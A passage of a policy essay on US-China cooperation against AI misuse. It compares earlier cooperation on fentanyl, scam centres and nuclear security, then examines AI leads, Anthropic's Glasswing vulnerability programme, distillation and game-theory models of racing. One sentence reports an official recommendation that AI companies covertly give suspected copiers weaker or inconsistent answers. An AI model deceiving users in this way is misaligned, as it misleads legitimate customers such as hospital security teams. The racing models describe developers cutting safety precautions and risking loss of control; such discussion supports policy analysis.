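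Deaths involving opioids fell by 10,732 in 2025, almost as much as overdose deaths overall. Scarcer fentanyl could explain that pattern, but so could wider use of naloxone, which works only on opioids. Better evidence would come from comparing places that had similar access to naloxone but where fentanyl became scarce at different times.

Suppliers also keep adapting. PBS (2026) reported that an American early-warning laboratory had identified 23 new drugs in less than five months of 2026, compared with 27 in all of 2025. One of them, cychlorphine, may be up to ten times as strong as fentanyl. Controls on one set of chemicals give suppliers a reason to look for others, much as an attacker looks for the least guarded AI model.

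China had little direct need for any of these measures, since fentanyl kills far fewer people there than in the United States. Washington therefore had to offer or threaten something. That can work, but it makes the safety measure a bargaining chip. China could stop cooperating because of a dispute over Taiwan, and an American president could raise the tariff again over something unrelated to drugs.

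### Scam centres

Chinese criminal groups run large scam centres in Southeast Asia, often with forced labour. A typical worker spends weeks befriending a stranger online, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. The UN's human rights office estimated in August 2023 that gangs were holding 220,000 people as forced labourers in these centres in Cambodia and Myanmar.

Cooperation against scam centers is the closest precedent for cooperation on AI misuse, because the scammers are non-state actors, defraud people in both countries, and already use AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) describes a Kenyan man, trafficked into a compound in Myanmar, who used ChatGPT to pose as a Texas cattle rancher, and a Chinese-language advertisement for face-swapping software that the advertiser claimed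 to have installed in more than 1,000 compounds.

The US and China had no published agreement on scam centres that amounted to a clear commitment. China acted mainly to protect its own people (Uren, 2026, *China Fights Scam Compounds … For China*). Its crackdown intensified after several Chinese citizens died trying to escape from a compound in Myanmar in October 2023. Beijing appears to have tacitly approved an offensive by armed groups there that promised to eliminate the compounds. Chinese courts later sentenced 39 members of one crime family, 11 of them to death.

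China reported a 30% fall in losses to online scams in 2024, while American losses rose by about 40%, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025). The report argues that China's crackdown pushed scam gangs towards Americans. The two percentages alone are weak evidence for this, because American losses might have risen anyway as gangs grew, adopted AI and learned to move money through cryptocurrency.

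Other evidence supports this explanation. After the crackdowns, gangs in the Myanmar town of Shwe Kokko began recruiting good English speakers, and centres in Laos used fake job advertisements to lure English-speaking Indians. Jason Tower, then at the United States Institute of Peace, testified that the crackdowns had "increased the cost of scamming in China dramatically" and that the gangs were turning to victims in the rest of the world, "especially Americans".

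Chinese law may have encouraged scammers to target foreigners. In 2021 China's highest court issued an opinion on overseas fraud against people inside China that appeared to leave out foreign victims. In July 2024 the court clarified in a second opinion that defrauding foreigners is also a crime, but foreign victims rarely complain to Chinese police, so prosecutors have little evidence. Some former scam workers have opened small operations in Chinese apartments and offices that target only foreigners, a practice known in Chinese as "foreigner butchering".

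The crackdown could still have reduced the two countries' combined losses, even if it caused all of the American increase. A 30% fall in China would outweigh a 40% rise in the United States if Chinese losses were originally more than a third larger than American losses. To use invented figures, if losses started at $12 billion in China and $6 billion in the United States, the combined total would fall by $1.2 billion. If they started at $6 billion in each country, it would rise by $600 million. Without comparable figures for the two countries, it is impossible to tell whether the total rose or fell, and Americans would be worse off in both cases.

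China's policing of scams has favored Chinese victims. In December 2025 its Ministry of Public Security offered rewards for 100 suspects wanted for scams "targeting Chinese citizens". Chinese officers have also taken seized computers and phones back to China, and Tower testified that China had been unwilling to share the data on them. That data could identify American victims, some of whom may still be sending money to scammers.

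Most governments put their own citizens first. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which warns people who are being scammed, focuses on victims in the United States. China protects its public partly through tight surveillance of social media and banking, which Americans might not accept. Congress created the Commission to watch for threats from China, so its account of Beijing's motives deserves some caution.

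The same caution applies to claims that Beijing controls the gangs. An American indictment of Chen Zhi, the alleged head of a scam empire in Cambodia, said that his group had bribed Chinese police and security officials for protection. But *Crime, Corruption, and Power* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China, did not find that the Chinese state directly controls the scam centres. Corruption and selective enforcement would be enough to explain most of what the Commission describes.

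Chen's case shows both the value and the limits of Chinese help. The United States indicted him in October 2025 and seized about $15 billion in Bitcoin, but China got him out of Cambodia in January 2026. His removal to China benefited the public in both countries by putting a powerful suspect in custody. It also limited foreign investigations into his ties to the Communist Party, according to *Testimony of Reva Price* (2026), which a Commission member gave to the Senate.

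The clearest joint success came in April 2026, when an operation by the FBI, Dubai Police and China's Ministry of Public Security led to at least 276 arrests and closed at least nine scam centres that targeted Americans (IRS, *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*, 2026). The announcement includes details of what Dubai, Thailand and the technology company Meta contributed, but not of China's part. China did at least join an operation against gangs that robbed Americans, which it had often neglected to do.

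One operation can't do much to an industry this large. The US Treasury estimates that in 2024 Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia. Experts cited in Semafor's *US, China join for rare cooperation in scam center raid* doubted that the problem would shrink significantly while corruption and lawlessness in the region continued. According to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026), the United States moved against Xinbi, a Chinese-run marketplace for scammers, in September 2026 and froze $52 million in a day. That is about 0.5% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024.

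AI makes it easier for gangs that lose access to Chinese victims to target Americans instead. They once needed fluent English speakers to do this, but chatbots now supply much of the English. An agreement against AI-assisted fraud would therefore have to cover victims in both countries explicitly. It could require each country to share evidence about the other's victims within a fixed time and to report how many cases it had opened on their behalf.

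### Nuclear security

The United States and the Soviet Union began cooperating on nuclear accidents while each had thousands of weapons aimed at the other. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. Each side wanted to know whether an explosion was an accident before it decided how to respond. The AI incident channel is based on the same idea.

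When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the main worry became theft of its nuclear weapons and uranium, because the new Russian state could barely pay the people guarding them. A US law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar provided money and equipment to secure or destroy the stockpile. Americans helped install fences, locks, cameras and radiation detectors, and trained staff to keep accurate inventories, none of which required either side to teach the other how to build better weapons.

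The results were large. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the Soviet warheads on their territory by the end of 1996. In 1994 an American team removed about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from a plant in Kazakhstan. Under another agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons between 1993 and 2013 and sold it as fuel for American power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts about 25 kg as enough for a bomb, so the 500 tonnes was enough for about 20,000 bombs.

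No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, but none had before 1991 either, so that alone is weak evidence that the cooperation worked. Terrorists may have lacked the skill to build one. The amount of uranium destroyed is better evidence, because thieves can't steal usable material that no longer exists. Russia also had its own reasons to take part, including money.

Checking was possible because uranium is a physical substance. Suppose a store starts the month with 1,000 kg, receives 50 kg and ships out 200 kg. It should then hold:

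1,000 + 50 − 200 = 850 kg.

If inspectors find only 845 kg, either 5 kg is missing or someone made a mistake. American monitors could also measure the uranium as Russian plants diluted it, and Russian monitors could check that the United States used it as fuel, so each side had evidence that didn't depend on the other's word.

The same accounting can't detect the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original behind. Inspectors can confirm that a company has its model, but not that nobody else has a copy. They could count the chips needed to train large models, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one does.

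Russia ended most joint work with the United States on securing its nuclear material at the end of 2014, after the two countries fell out over Ukraine. But by then the diluted uranium was already in American reactors. AI cooperation could also aim for some lasting results. For example, if one country tells the other about a flaw in hospital software and the hospitals fix it, the fix remains even if talks later collapse.

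China is also in a much stronger position than Russia was in the 1990s. It doesn't need American money to secure its AI laboratories, and it would probably refuse American monitors inside them. The 1971 agreement, between two confident rivals, is therefore a more realistic model for the incident channel than the 1990s programmes.

### Three conditions for success

Three conditions help explain why some of these efforts did better than others. The threat has to harm people in both countries, and attackers must not be able to easily spare one of them. Each government has to be able to check the result. And the work has to continue when the governments quarrel about something else.

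| Case | Common victim | Result each side can check | Protection from other disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hacking | Weak: Washington was the main complainant | Partial: companies detect some break-ins | Weak: hacking returned as trade tensions grew |
| Fentanyl | Weak: most victims were American | Partial: laws and seizures are visible, causes of deaths are not | Weak: talks stopped over Taiwan |
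| Scam centres | Partial: gangs can choose whom to rob | Partial: arrests are visible, total losses are not | Largely untested |
| Nuclear security | Strong | Strong for known material | Moderate: joint work lasted over 20 years |

Only some harms from AI misuse meet the first condition. An engineered virus would spread through both countries, and so might malicious code that copies itself between computers. Anyone who released either couldn't be sure of sparing Chinese or American people. Fraud and extortion don't meet the condition because criminals can choose their victims, and a government may tolerate criminals who rob foreigners. This is a strong reason to begin cooperation with biological misuse, even though fraud does more recorded harm.

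It partly meets the second. Each country can test the other's open-weight models without asking permission, as CAISI already does. Each would also know whether the other had answered an alert on time. But neither can track downloaded copies, and closed models are harder to test because the company controls what a tester sees.

AI misuse doesn't yet meet the third condition. The officials who run the AI dialogue also negotiate tariffs, and the fentanyl talks show how quickly an unrelated dispute can stop useful work. Technical staff who are in contact every week might keep working together when ministers can't meet, if both governments have told them in advance to do so. Working through a third country, as police did in Dubai, could also help, but that operation took place during a trade truce, so it doesn't show that the method would work in a crisis.

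## Does a US lead in AI protect people better?

Unlike cooperation, a lead in AI doesn't depend on Beijing's goodwill, which is much of its appeal in Washington. Supporters expect a lead to give defenders time to fix weaknesses, give American negotiators bargaining power, and prevent China from gaining dominance it might abuse. They also assume that the United States can keep its lead. The evidence is strongest that a lead gives defenders time, although they have left much of that time unused.

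### Time for defenders

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far of whether a US lead protects people better. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it had already used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and others so they could fix their software before criminals had a similar tool. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

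Some partners fixed their flaws quickly. Using Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model (The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*). Everyone who updated Firefox benefited.

Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a list of some of the results. By early September the list had 26,153 findings, of which maintainers had fixed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, a downloadable model about as good as Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, in August, so at most about 200 of the listed fixes came before that release. By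 2 November the list had 37,966 findings and 217 fixes (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

The fixes counted in November amount to 0.6% of all findings, but that figure is unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic had told them about only 5,083 of the flaws on its list. They had fixed about 4% of those 5,083. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the list also leaves out most of the programme, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find flaws in their own products and fix them silently. The true number of fixes is therefore higher, perhaps much higher.

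The main shortage is of people to check what the model finds. In October Anthropic said the model had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. At that rate, roughly 1,000 a month since the launch, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years. The company has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving volunteers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 described no security flaw and six were confirmed as minor flaws.

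Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps assess how much of this depended on having the best model. It separates finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. Epoch combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure attack-building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

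The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, so people may have found more because they searched more. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch thinks the model's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are dangerous. That is still useful when checking reported flaws is the bottleneck.

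Faster American progress protects people only if it widens the gap between when an ability arrives in America and when copies arrive elsewhere, because that gap is the time defenders have. Being seven months ahead of the trend is therefore different from being seven months ahead of China. If an ability and its copies both arrive seven months early, defenders have no more time than before.

### When a head start is long enough

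A head start protects an organisation from a particular flaw only if

time to find + check + fix + install < time until attackers can find and use it.

For attacks of the kind GLM-5.3 can build, the US lead lasted less than five months. Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 12 months to catch up. Defenders need that time to fix flaws in their software. Writing a fix for a serious flaw took about two weeks on average, but installing it can take much longer. Moody's found that flaws which attackers were already exploiting typically took three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. A browser can update itself overnight, while a hospital may have to test the update on its scanners first.

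Since organisations patch at different speeds, a lead protects some of them and not others. Suppose that each unpatched organisation has the same chance of patching every month. If half of them have patched after *m* months, the share that have patched by the end of a lead of *L* months is

1 − 2^(−L/m).

| Half have patched after | 4-month lead | 8-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 99.6% | Nearly 100% |
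| 3 months | 60% | 84% | 99.6% |
| 12 months | 21% | 37% | 75% |

The formula is a simplification, and some organisations run equipment so old that nobody will ever fix it. But the formula still shows who would gain from a longer lead. Organisations that patch within weeks hardly need one. Among slow ones, which probably include many hospitals and local water companies, extending the lead from 8 months to 24 would double the share protected. Cutting their patching time from 12 months to 3 would help even more, protecting 84% of them with no change in the lead. Helping hospitals patch faster also would not provoke China.

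Releasing a fix for a software flaw can create a new danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The research firm Gartner warned that the time between a patch and the first attack using it has "collapsed", according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. A hospital that delays installing a fix may therefore be in more danger after its release than before. A US lead in AI can't help much with this, because cheap downloadable models can already build attacks from publicly known flaws.

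A US lead in AI protects people less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks severe biological risks may be harder to manage than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). No company can release a defense against a new virus overnight, as it might with a software update. A few months' lead would help only if governments used the time for specific measures, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers.

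### Bargaining power

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks talks will achieve little until China is further behind. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published just before the May summit, he accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries and that they will eventually have to cooperate. But he argues that Beijing worries more about losing to America than about non-state actors. He says China is only months behind, so it hopes to catch up and won't accept limits that would prevent this. He also says it uses safety talks to press for chips, and points out that Washington sent technical experts to the Geneva talks while Beijing sent diplomats.

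McGuire would therefore combine "maximum pressure" with talks limited to AI safety, in which chips would not be negotiable. The United States would close every loophole in its export controls, which he thinks could extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If China were that far behind and still losing ground, it would have a reason to want limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to keep its promises, for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating. McGuire rejects the two alternatives he sees, which are to let China catch up and trust it, or to wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change China's mind.

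His plan requires Washington to limit American AI, which is why Beijing would want the deal. Trump opposes any slowdown, and a 24-month lead might give an American president even less reason to accept limits.

The history McGuire uses also fits poorly with his argument. He writes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within a year. But the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the earlier talks. If a large lead were enough to make a rival agree, agreement should have come sooner. Fear after the crisis seems to have mattered more than the US lead.

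Bessent makes the weaker claim that Beijing will talk only because of the US lead. He has also threatened sanctions, which he said "will be on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft (WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper published on the first day of the May summit, likewise says that safety talks have the best prospects when America has a large advantage, but it gives no example of this happening.

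The best evidence that pressure on China works comes from issues other than AI. The threat of sanctions helped produce the 2015 hacking agreement, and a tariff came before China's restrictions on 13 drug-making chemicals. In both cases Beijing changed behaviour that it could change without much harm to its interests, and the hacking later returned. Neither deal required China to hold back a technology on which it thinks its future depends.

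There is little evidence from AI itself. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September 2026, while US chip controls were in force and barely two weeks after US agencies had accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying, so pressure didn't prevent the agreement. But McGuire himself writes that China had long wanted an AI dialogue, so agreeing to one was hardly a concession. The US tightened its chip rules again in November, and neither government seems to have published anything about the exchange due that month. If the exchange didn't happen, the new rule is one possible reason.

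Pressure on China may also backfire. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report suggesting that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI development, before the advantage became permanent. This is speculation, but a war over Taiwan would probably kill far more people than most kinds of AI misuse.

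The United States needs less bargaining power to win China's cooperation against AI misuse by non-state actors than to win a general treaty, because Chinese police have their own reasons to stop a lone attacker with a pathogen. Leverage would matter most for open-weight models, since Chinese companies would lose customers and prestige under a rule against releasing dangerous ones. No one has yet shown that American pressure can persuade China to adopt such a rule.

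### The danger of a Chinese lead

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that democracies should slow AI development, but only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. With an eight-month lead, American companies could spend up to eight months on caution. Trump also wants to keep the lead, but he doesn't want to use it to slow down.

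If China overtook the US, Amodei expects its developers to take risks of losing control of AI, which American companies are trying to avoid. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he writes that even if nothing went wrong, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

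Bauschard replies that building drones takes factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, and China might lead in several of these whichever country has the best AI model. A lead on a general ranking matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter.

Anthropic's *2028* paper gives more attention to repression. Dictatorships have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do more of that work. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. It also argues that China has helped other autocrats by exporting such technology.

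Most of the victims would be Chinese. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei concedes this, and objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. If we count citizens of both countries, harm to Chinese people is reason enough for concern, but it is much less clear that an American lead would protect them. China built the Xinjiang surveillance system without leading in AI, and a model a year behind the best could still read messages and match faces. Chip controls might limit the scale of this surveillance, but there is little public evidence so far that they have.

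The danger to foreigners is clearest in hacking, for which Anthropic has already accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its model. The *2028* paper says that if a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to the paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He finds the point partly valid, because Chinese rules require some companies to report software flaws to the government. But the rules don't make clear who must report, and Ding cites a study that casts doubt on whether the ministry in charge could handle so many reports.

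Ding also objects more broadly that Anthropic treats its beliefs as settled, and he lists seven assumptions that the paper leaves unexamined. One is that AI able to transform the economy will arrive by 2028, when Amodei had earlier given 2026 or 2027. Another is that armies will adopt new abilities in "weeks, not years", whereas Ding's research found that electricity took decades to change how armies worked. A third is that China would adopt AI faster than America, although Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at about half the American rate. He also rejects the idea that there are only two possible futures, one led by democracies and the other by dictators. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

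His doubts about the timetable are now his weakest point. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The point about slow adoption is more convincing for armies and whole economies, but it doesn't apply to criminals, who have no procurement rules and can use a new model the day it comes out. So a lead of some months may matter less to the military balance than Anthropic expects, but still matter a good deal for crime.

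Anthropic also stands to gain from the policies it recommends. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was leading the AI industry and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's essay came out. Tighter controls on Chinese rivals would help it keep that lead. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made the same accusation, and The Decoder noted that Anthropic sells a product to protect against the kind of attack Glasswing publicises. But the company has also given up some sales. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve China and any company with a majority Chinese owner.

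A commercial motive is a good reason to look for outside evidence, though it doesn't make a claim false. The government's tests support the *2028* paper's claim about weak Chinese safeguards, but not the claim about military domination, which remains a forecast.

### Keeping the lead

Export controls seem to have left China very short of computing power. According to an analysis cited in the *2028* paper, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% as much as American firms this year. Chinese executives also describe the shortage as serious, and one told an interviewer that a supply of restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Part of the shortage would exist without the controls, since China was already behind in chipmaking when they began.

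But the US's enormous advantage in chips has given it a lead of only months in models. Anthropic and McGuire attribute this mainly to leaks in the export controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal. The November rule was meant to close that route, but it is too early to tell whether it has.

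Distillation is the other suspected leak. In their advisory of 8 September, the US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024, partly through resellers that hid their customers' locations. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the allegations against each company, including that Z.ai used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. Anthropic had earlier counted 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which is few enough for many of them to pass as busy customers.

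The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' work. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said that companies everywhere use the technique, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The large volume of copied text doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. If the agencies are right, the US lead should grow noticeably once American companies block the practice, but it won't grow much if Chinese engineers made most of the progress themselves.

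Such copying is difficult to block. The agencies advise companies to look for accounts that run nonstop, and to give suspected copiers weaker or inconsistent answers without telling them. A hospital's security team that scans its software around the clock might look much the same. The team could unknowingly receive worse answers if a company wrongly suspects it.

More basically, keeping a lead conflicts with using it. AI companies earn money by selling access to their models, and any customer might copy them. Companies can protect the lead by withholding their best models, but then defenders can't use them either. The government's June order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's newest models had this effect abroad. The government cited undefined national security concerns (Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*) and applied the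 order to foreigners in friendly countries as well as hostile ones, so a British or Japanese hospital couldn't use Mythos 5 to look for flaws.

The order also came too late to stop copying from earlier models. Z.ai had allegedly distilled Claude Opus 4.8 by midyear, and released GLM-5.3 about two months after the order.

The United States can probably stay ahead for some time, and late-November reporting suggested that its general lead might be growing. But McGuire's estimate of an 18-to-24-month lead and Anthropic's of 12 to 24 months both assume that Washington closes nearly all the leaks at once. The lead in hacking, which matters more for misuse, has lately been only four to seven months. Ding shares Chan's concern that controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking, and thinks it matters more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power. Anthropic sees little sign of such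 a speed-up yet. The short-run evidence favours Anthropic, but Ding's concern is about a longer period than anyone has been able to observe.

### The same argument from Beijing

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his warning about AI, which was partly about the United States, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He cited the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and wrote that "certain nations and organizations" had become a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He also wrote that foreign spies were using AI to collect Chinese citizens' personal information. Anthropic describes very similar dangers from a Chinese lead in AI.

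His fear has some basis. The Council on Foreign Relations article mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive hacking, presumably against China and Iran. The Global Times also argued that shutting China out of AI development would increase the risk of losing control of AI (Laurie Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). This could happen if Chinese laboratories had to learn by trial and error what American ones already know.

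The US and China can both be right that leading in AI would protect their own people from the other government's attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state hackers do $10 billion of harm a year to the public in whichever country is behind and $4 billion in the country that is ahead. Compared with a Chinese lead, an American lead would then reduce the harm to Americans by $6 billion a year and increase the harm to Chinese people by the same amount, leaving the total at $14 billion.

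A lead lowers that total only if one government would use it with more restraint than the other. Amodei believes that elected governments would. Courts, opposition parties and a free press do make a real difference, but they protect Americans from their own government much better than they protect Chinese people from American hackers. Amodei doesn't fully trust democratic governments either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that AI could help them escape oversight and proposes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Someone who finds the difference between the two systems decisive should favour an American lead for everyone's sake, but someone in Shanghai who doubts that Washington would show restraint towards China has no such reason to favour it.

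A country can protect its people from criminals without making another country less safe, as when a hospital in Shanghai fixes its software. But Glasswing helped the US and China very unequally. Its partners came from more than 15 countries, but Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers kept out Chinese hospitals and banks. Those hospitals and banks still benefited when a partner fixed a product they also use, such as Firefox, but flaws in Chinese-made hospital and banking software probably got much less attention.

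Anthropic had a serious reason for the ban. Anyone who can use Mythos to protect a bank can also use it to attack one, and the company could hardly be sure that login details given to a Chinese bank would stay there. It could have offered something narrower, such as having its own staff scan Chinese software and report the flaws. Since May it has let Glasswing partners share their findings outside the programme. Sharing flaws still carries a risk, because the Chinese government might learn of one before everyone had fixed it and use it against foreign targets.

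Chinese defenders got a comparable tool in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. A hospital in Shanghai could download it and search its own systems for flaws, but criminals could also download it to look for flaws that would let them steal from hospitals in either country.

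## What does racing cost in safety and money?

Racing makes AI less safe when a developer skips precautions to release a model sooner. Game theory shows how this can happen even if every developer fears a disaster. Since 2025, companies have rushed some tests and politicians have opposed rules in the name of beating China, but some companies have also slowed down. Much of the pressure seems to come from other American companies. The cost to households is harder to establish. The largest part of it may be a greater risk of war, for which there is no sound estimate.

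### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

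A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth

s(1 − e)

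to the follower. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D* and finish first, which is worth almost

s − D.

Undercutting pays only if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = the smaller of 1 and D/e.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. Some examples:

| Lead (*D*) | Hostility (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
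|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

A larger lead and lower hostility both raise safety, so the model supports part of each side's case. But in the model, a Chinese lead would raise safety as much as an American one. Higher hostility can also cancel the benefit of a larger lead. If chip controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled hostility from 0.5 to 1, safety would stay at 0.4.

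More competitors make a disaster more likely. If every team has a random ability between 0 and 1 and hostility is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing teams' abilities can also raise the risk. If two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the chance falls from 67% to 50%, because the leader doesn't find out that a rival is close behind and cut its precautions in response.

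The model assumes a race with one winner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects this, because the first country to build a superhuman AI could overpower all the others. Another school expects AI to replace a lot of human work without giving anyone that kind of power. If the second school is right, no country wins outright, and a developer loses much less by being a few months behind.

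The model also covers accidents, not misuse, and has no third parties. Once the race ends, the loser's AI plays no further part. But criminals could use the loser's AI too, and would probably prefer it if it had weaker safeguards. A rough extension of the model is to treat the follower's safety level as a measure of its safeguards. To hold the leader's safety at D/e, the follower has to stay just behind, with a safety of D/e − D. At maximum hostility (e = 1), the follower's safety is zero, however long the lead (D). At half that hostility, it is 0.2 for a lead of 0.2. So against misuse, lower hostility may help more than a longer lead. This stretches the model a long way, since a follower may also add safeguards because its own law requires them.

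### What later models change

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler model, in which two countries can each pause, or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. If they fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. The leader could also pause while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. An American lead could therefore make the US more careful and China less careful.

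*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion, that both countries will race however large the potential catastrophe. A catastrophe would hurt a country whether that country or its rival caused it, so the harm counts equally for racing and for holding back and doesn't affect the choice. The two papers disagree on whether a country's own restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, which it doesn't if a pause only leaves the rival to take the same gamble.

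Restraint can last longer when each side can see and answer what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate, *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

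(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

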